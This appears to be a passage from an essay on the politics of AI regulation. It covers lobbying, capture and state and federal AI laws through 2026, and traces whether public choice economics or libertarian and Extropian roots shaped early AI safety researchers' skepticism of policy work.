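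That same month Newsom signed two bills the actors' union had wanted, which limit the use of digital copies of performers. The result, protection for a small, organized group and nothing to prevent catastrophe, is close to what Maxwell Tabarrok expected.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine would be less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

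The weakness of SB 53 is consistent with capture, but the law spares newcomers, and Stigler would have expected it to burden them. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and state legislators introduced some 370 measures on AI in the first half of 2026, according to Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026). Any capture of the states by the industry has therefore not been very thorough.

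Guha and colleagues report that the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022, and the campaign finance tracker OpenSecrets counted 648 in 2024. OpenAI increased its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. That is small for a company that investors then valued at $157 billion, which fits Tullock's observation that firms spend little on lobbying relative to the value of the favors they seek.

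Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Olson's theory predicts that companies will organize before the public does, but it gives little basis for predicting what happens when they organize against each other.

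These figures don't show what the money bought. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, lopsided rules or no rules. These are the impressions of a small group, and the study can't show that any particular law would have been different without the companies. Guha and colleagues add that legislators depend on the industry for information about the risks, which gives companies influence even over officials who want nothing from them.

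The industry's clearest defeat came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI laws from a budget bill. Several large companies and investors had wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but senators had also heard from governors, state attorneys general and parents' groups. Most feared that voters would blame them if states could no longer protect children from chatbots, and that fear easily outweighed the industry's concentrated money.

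President Trump then pursued the same goal with a December 2025 order that sought to override state laws, and in March 2026 his administration urged Congress to adopt a single national standard. The June order on voluntary testing was a scaled-back version of a draft that, as Koonin recounts, the president had withdrawn because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

Capture would explain all three moves, and so would a sincere belief that the United States has to stay ahead of China. It is nearly impossible to tell which explanation is right when the companies and the president want the same thing. Their wishes diverged over the June ban on Anthropic's Fable 5, which hurt a leading company badly. Officials could expect people to blame them for the flaw that prompted the ban, so an administration that was generally lenient about AI acted severely on this one visible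 problem.

Koonin explains the government's reluctance in a way that fits neither theory. He thinks restraint is politically unsustainable because too many people gain from AI, including cancer doctors, farmers, teachers and eventually every patient. Olson's theory implies that these gains are spread too widely for the people who receive them to organize. Koonin may be overestimating their influence. So far the companies have done most of the lobbying, and he notes that much of the public's energy has gone into opposing particular uses of AI, such as in hiring and policing.

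The most recent federal step is also voluntary. President Trump and leading AI companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

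Those standards will be a better test than the accord if people make their predictions now. If the companies have captured the process, the standards will probably require little more than the six already do, and the auditors will probably depend on those companies for future business. If officials are mainly afraid of blame, the standards will probably be strict about whatever went wrong most recently and vague about dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone.

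## How much of the skepticism came from public choice

Public choice theory could be right about officials and still have had little to do with why early AI safety researchers kept away from them. Three explanations for the researchers' attitude seem plausible, and each predicts something different:

- If the George Mason economists taught them to distrust government, the distrust should appear or grow after the two groups came into contact. The researchers should use the economists' arguments, such as regulatory capture, and some of them should say where they learned them.
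- If both groups drew on older libertarian and transhumanist ideas, the distrust should be older than the contact. It should apply to government in general, and many of the reasons should be about freedom and force.
- If the distrust came from beliefs about AI, the reasons should be about speed, secrecy and technical difficulty. They should persuade people who aren't libertarians. People should also change their minds about policy work when they change their minds about AI, even if they think no better of officials.

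These can all be partly true, since someone who already dislikes regulation will more easily accept an argument against regulating AI.

### The Extropians mailing list

The economist Robin Hanson could have influenced Yudkowsky's views on regulation before the two shared a blog. Yudkowsky dismissed AI regulation in 2001 and 2003, years before the blog, but he and Hanson had been arguing on the Extropians' mailing list since at least September 1998. The Extropians were a group of futurists who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Other members included Nick Bostrom and Wei Dai, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post announcing a new way to browse the list's archive.

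The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. Goertzel was a critic of the movement, but members' own messages support his description. In November 1993 a man who had been reading the Extropians' list for some time remarked that everyone on it seemed to think government intervention was undesirable, and asked what Extropians should do about it. Timothy May (1993), who wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, replied that some of them expected strong cryptography to weaken the state, perhaps until it collapsed. In March 1999 a member named Mark argued that if government inevitably grows into a monstrosity, people should get rid of it. But in *Call To Libertarians*, a message to a later version of the list, a veteran remembered at least one socialist member.

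By these standards Hanson was a moderate. In February 1997, while still at Caltech, he told another member that calling governments "evil" wouldn't persuade anybody to do without them. He thought that since legislatures exist, it made sense to discuss how to improve them.

Someone on the list had proposed choosing legislators at random, because voters seemed to judge politicians by their advertising and the money they brought to their districts. Hanson (1997), in *POLI*, answered that a candidate could already promise to give up the seat to a randomly chosen constituent. Since no candidates did this, he suspected that voters didn't trust a random person to do as well. His reply seems to fit Caplan's recollection that Hanson wouldn't accept a theory of politics that assumed people were foolish.

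Hanson did criticize regulators. In *New option*, a December 1997 message about how to run the list, he recalled how they had treated American railroads. When trucks began to take away freight business, the regulators wouldn't let the railroads cut their freight prices, because the income from freight paid for passenger trains. The railroads lost most of their freight and went out of business, and the government now subsidizes passenger trains directly. This is a story of government failure without regulatory capture, whereas Stigler had used the same regulators as an example of officials who favored the railroads.

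In September 1998, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI would change the world. The selection Hanson kept on his website, *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), includes Yudkowsky's illustration of explosive growth. Suppose computers that can do research as well as people take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, after which computing power is infinite. Hanson called this the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen, but he didn't believe it. He wrote that nobody would expect computer hardware to improve twice as fast if the number of people researching it doubled next year.

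Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it only as an illustration. He also wrote that, with a Manhattan Project and a computer as powerful as a human brain, he thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the rest of the change to follow between an hour and a year later. Someone who believed this had little reason to lobby Congress during those five years, regardless of his opinion of its members.

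Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about futarchy in the summer of 2000 was closer to public choice. Yudkowsky worried that one "wild-eyed millionaire" could ruin a system of government based on betting markets. Hanson, who had by then moved to George Mason, answered that such questions are always comparative, so Yudkowsky should ask how much harm the same millionaire could do under other institutions. Buchanan had answered the economists of his day in the same way, though he was discussing government rather than betting markets.

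The paper for which Hanson thanked Yudkowsky that September had also received comments at a George Mason seminar on public choice. Hanson (2004) thanked him again in a paper first written in April 2001 and partly funded by the Center for Study of Public Choice. So by the time Yudkowsky wrote against AI regulation in 2001, he knew one George Mason economist fairly well and had probably seen a summary of the public choice case against government. Any assessment of whether the economists influenced him should therefore start with these earlier contacts rather than with Overcoming Bias.

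### What Yudkowsky already believed

By the summer of 2000, Yudkowsky had opposed regulating new technology for at least a year. On September 1, 1999, another member of the list wrote that he wouldn't object if governments banned the tools for nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* that bans would leave such technologies to "renegade states and criminals". His automatic signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians".

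He wrote a fuller version for *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000), a statement of beliefs for people who wanted to create smarter-than-human intelligence. He said that their movement grew out of "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which grew out of libertarian science fiction. (Anarchocapitalists want markets to replace the state completely.) If the enemies of technology had their way, he joked, penicillin would still be in trials at the Food and Drug Administration. But he added that an intellectual heritage "isn't an argument", and gave four reasons for not suppressing technologies:

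1. Some futurists feared AI and others feared nanotechnology. If each group tried to suppress what it feared, they would use up their energy sabotaging one another, and less farsighted people would take over.
2. A ban in the Western democracies would hand the technology to rogue states or terrorists.
3. Panic spreads, so a Congress that had learned to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI.
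4. Nobody understands the future well enough to know which technologies to stop. Building the hardware for AI might require nanotechnology, for example.

All four reasons would still apply if every official were honest and unselfish. Public choice theory isn't needed for any of them.

The reasons also aren't specific to AI. Yudkowsky used them to oppose regulating nanotechnology, which he expected to cause "a planetwide and very short war". This suggests a general dislike of regulation, which he freely admitted that he and his friends had.

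But he had another motive, which came from his beliefs about AI. He thought AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did, and that it could end poverty, disease and death. Since 150,000 people were dying every day, he wanted AI as soon as possible. On this view, even a government with perfect motives would have let more than 500 million people die if it delayed AI by ten years to study it carefully. A few years later he worried much more about unsafe AI, but by then he was used to thinking of regulators as an obstacle.

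Yudkowsky was also not consistently against force. Later the same day in 1999, he explained that he opposed suppressing the invention of dangerous technologies but supported stopping their spread. If the company Zyvex developed nanotechnology, he wrote, it should conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get it. He probably did not learn this from libertarians or economists. It resembles his later hope that the first safe AI would prevent the creation of dangerous ones.

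### What people say influenced them

Yudkowsky has explained his politics several times without mentioning public choice theory. In 2000 he mentioned anarchocapitalism and science fiction. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalled reading P. J. O'Rourke as a child and concluding that government is violence, and he also mentioned Heinlein and Orwell. O'Rourke's line about taxes and guns is a moral argument about force that would apply equally to a government of wise and selfless officials.

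In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel reports that Yudkowsky traced his libertarianism partly to a personal experience. After seventh grade, Yudkowsky suffered from an unexplained lack of energy. His parents tried to help in various ways, but he recovered only when they let him take charge of his own life. He told people that this had taught him how much damage loving, well-meaning adults can do when they don't understand. He thought governments fail their citizens in the same way, especially with new technology.

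This is close to the case Yudkowsky made against Congress in 2001 and 2003, when he said that its members didn't understand AI or realize how little they knew about it. Buchanan criticized economists for assuming that officials were benevolent, but Yudkowsky was willing to assume this and still expected officials to fail.

People's accounts of their own influences aren't very reliable. People often forget where they picked up an argument, and a book they loved at ten makes a better story than an economics paper they commented on at twenty. But Yudkowsky described his libertarian background in 2000, when the influence was recent, and his account 26 years later is much the same.

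Economists clearly influenced some of his other views. In a much later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he would do everything that "smart economists have been yelling about" and that almost no country does. He wanted to tax consumption and land instead of income, subsidize low wages instead of setting a minimum wage, and make it easier to build housing. He also wanted to copy Singapore's health care and Estonia's online government services, which suggests he didn't think officials always fail.

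There is less evidence about other people. Scott Alexander called himself "sort-of-libertarian" in 2022 but didn't say where that view came from. The LessWrong commenter who noticed that he would oppose regulation even if it worked gave a moral reason unrelated to incentives.

### Which arguments they used

Two arguments recur in the best-known writing on AI strategy between 2001 and 2022. One is that officials or the public won't understand AI well enough to make good rules. Yudkowsky relied on it in his exchanges with Hibbard, Muehlhauser used a milder form in 2012, and Grace heard it often enough to answer it in 2022. The other is that someone will ignore the rules and build the AI anyway. The examples given were a lone hacker in 2001, and Facebook and China in Alexander's essay.

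Arguments about officials' self-interest are much rarer, and they don't always count against officials. In 2006 Yudkowsky pointed out that governments need a world to live in, and in 2013 several people around MIRI hoped that leaders' selfishness would make them careful. Alexander suggested that safety advocates might use regulatory capture to get the rules they wanted. Yudkowsky's clearest public choice argument, that bureaucrats have career incentives to ban things, is in a 2007 post on consumer products.

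People may have said nothing about selfish officials because everyone already assumed officials were selfish. But Yudkowsky didn't bring up regulatory capture even in 2003, when Hibbard proposed a federal agency to monitor very rich companies, though he had probably come across the public choice case three years earlier.

Arguments about regulatory capture became much more common after 2022, when legislators were writing bills. Maxwell Tabarrok, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo all discussed it in 2024. By then MIRI had spent two decades doing almost no policy work. Public choice therefore explains the later resistance to AI laws much better than it explains why so few people sought such laws earlier.

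The reasons specific to AI also persuaded people who weren't libertarians, as we would expect if those reasons accounted for much of the skepticism. Hibbard, who wanted the government to regulate AI, agreed in 2003 that a hard takeoff would leave no time for it. Goertzel thought the same, three years after he had attacked the Extropians for their politics. Alexander wrote a long FAQ against libertarianism around 2012, but ten years later he hesitated to oppose the AI companies, mainly because he feared who would take their place.

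MIRI's change of strategy in 2023 supports the same conclusion, since it didn't depend on a higher opinion of officials' motives. But it did depend partly on finding politicians more willing to listen, so MIRI's low opinion of them had mattered too.

### The politics of LessWrong's readers

Surveys of LessWrong readers show that libertarians were a large minority. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists the number of responses to each survey since 2009. The table gives four of the years in which the survey asked people to choose a political label.

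| Year | Responses | Libertarian | Liberal | Social democrat or socialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.3% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 186 | 33.9% | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |

The libertarian share fell from about a third in 2011 to a quarter in 2014, and was again a quarter in 2023. The high figure for 2022 is based on only 56 libertarians, and *2022 Survey Results* reports a mistake in how the form handled the answer "Other". Write-in answers may have drawn people away from the other labels. The answer choices also varied from year to year, so small changes mean little.

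In the 2014 survey, readers gave their views on taxes and the minimum wage on a scale from 1 (lower) to 5 (higher). The average answers were 3.14 for taxes and 3.21 for the minimum wage, both slightly in favor of raising them. If most readers had absorbed George Mason economics, they would presumably have wanted both lowered. They clearly hadn't adopted the economists' whole outlook, but the economists could still have influenced them, since a person can want higher taxes and still distrust regulators.

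A libertarian minority could probably have set the tone anyway, because the surveys covered readers, who didn't choose MIRI's strategy. Even if someone had picked five leaders at random from the 2011 respondents, libertarians would have been a majority about one time in five. In fact, Yudkowsky chose the strategy around 2000, wrote much of what the readers later read, and recruited people who found it convincing. When he announced his own list in April 1999, in *LIST* (Yudkowsky 1999), he described the Extropians list as its "original parent". According to Deku-shrub, some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4, the list Yudkowsky started in 2000.

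Still, roughly three in five readers in 2011 were liberals or socialists, and they don't seem to have pushed MIRI toward Washington. They argued with Yudkowsky about many other things, including whether politics kills the mind. They may have deferred to him on AI, or found his reasons good without sharing his politics, but we can't tell which from the surveys.

### Histories of the community

Popular histories of the rationalists tend to start with the Extropians. Jon Evans's *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023) traces rationalism, effective altruism, cryptocurrency and modern thinking about AI to "an obscure 1990s mailing list". Maxwell Tabarrok's *a double feature on the extropians* (2023) describes the Extropians as libertarian technology enthusiasts whose influence is strongest among rationalists and effective altruists.

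The membership supports this. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 early contributors to Overcoming Bias, taken from one of the first snapshots of the blog. Among them, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hal Finney, an early Bitcoin developer, had all been on the Extropians list together.

But shared membership doesn't show which ideas people kept. Bostrom came from the same mailing list as Yudkowsky and went on to found an institute at Oxford that took up much of the work on AI strategy. Yudkowsky may also have picked up some economists' arguments from the Extropians before he ever spoke to Hanson. According to Goertzel, Max More, who started the movement, had mainly studied economics at Oxford, from a libertarian point of view.

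The best guess is that Yudkowsky's distrust of government came from libertarian reading and his own experience, and that his beliefs about AI then gave him stronger reasons to avoid policy work. Hanson may have sharpened some of his arguments but arrived too late to have started them. The guess is much less certain for people who joined after 2006, because they met Yudkowsky's conclusions, Hanson's economics and the Extropians' libertarianism on the same blog, often in the same week.

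### Evidence that would settle the question

The Extropians archive makes a good test possible. A researcher could collect every message on Extropians, SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong up to 2022 that discusses whether governments should control AI or nanotechnology. Readers who didn't know the dates or authors could then sort the reasons into groups, such as selfish officials, ignorant officials, the wrongness of force, and rivals who would ignore the rules. If the economists influenced this skepticism, arguments about selfish officials should become more common after November 2006, especially among people who cite Hanson or Caplan. If those arguments were just as common in 1997, the economists probably added little.

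Comparing people who came to AI safety by different routes would also help. Yudkowsky began publishing his fan fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in February 2010, and several of MIRI's larger donors discovered the institute through it. Many of its readers had presumably never heard of George Mason University. If they were as skeptical of policy work as people who had come through Overcoming Bias, the economics on the blog wasn't the main cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since both groups went on to read LessWrong, and people who like economics blogs may be more libertarian to begin with.

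Interviews with MIRI's early staff and donors could fill some of the gaps, especially if the interviewers asked for old emails and reading lists as well as memories. The most useful interviewees would be people who expected a hard takeoff but had never liked libertarian politics. If they also thought in 2005 that lobbying governments was pointless, beliefs about AI were probably enough to produce that view without public choice economics.
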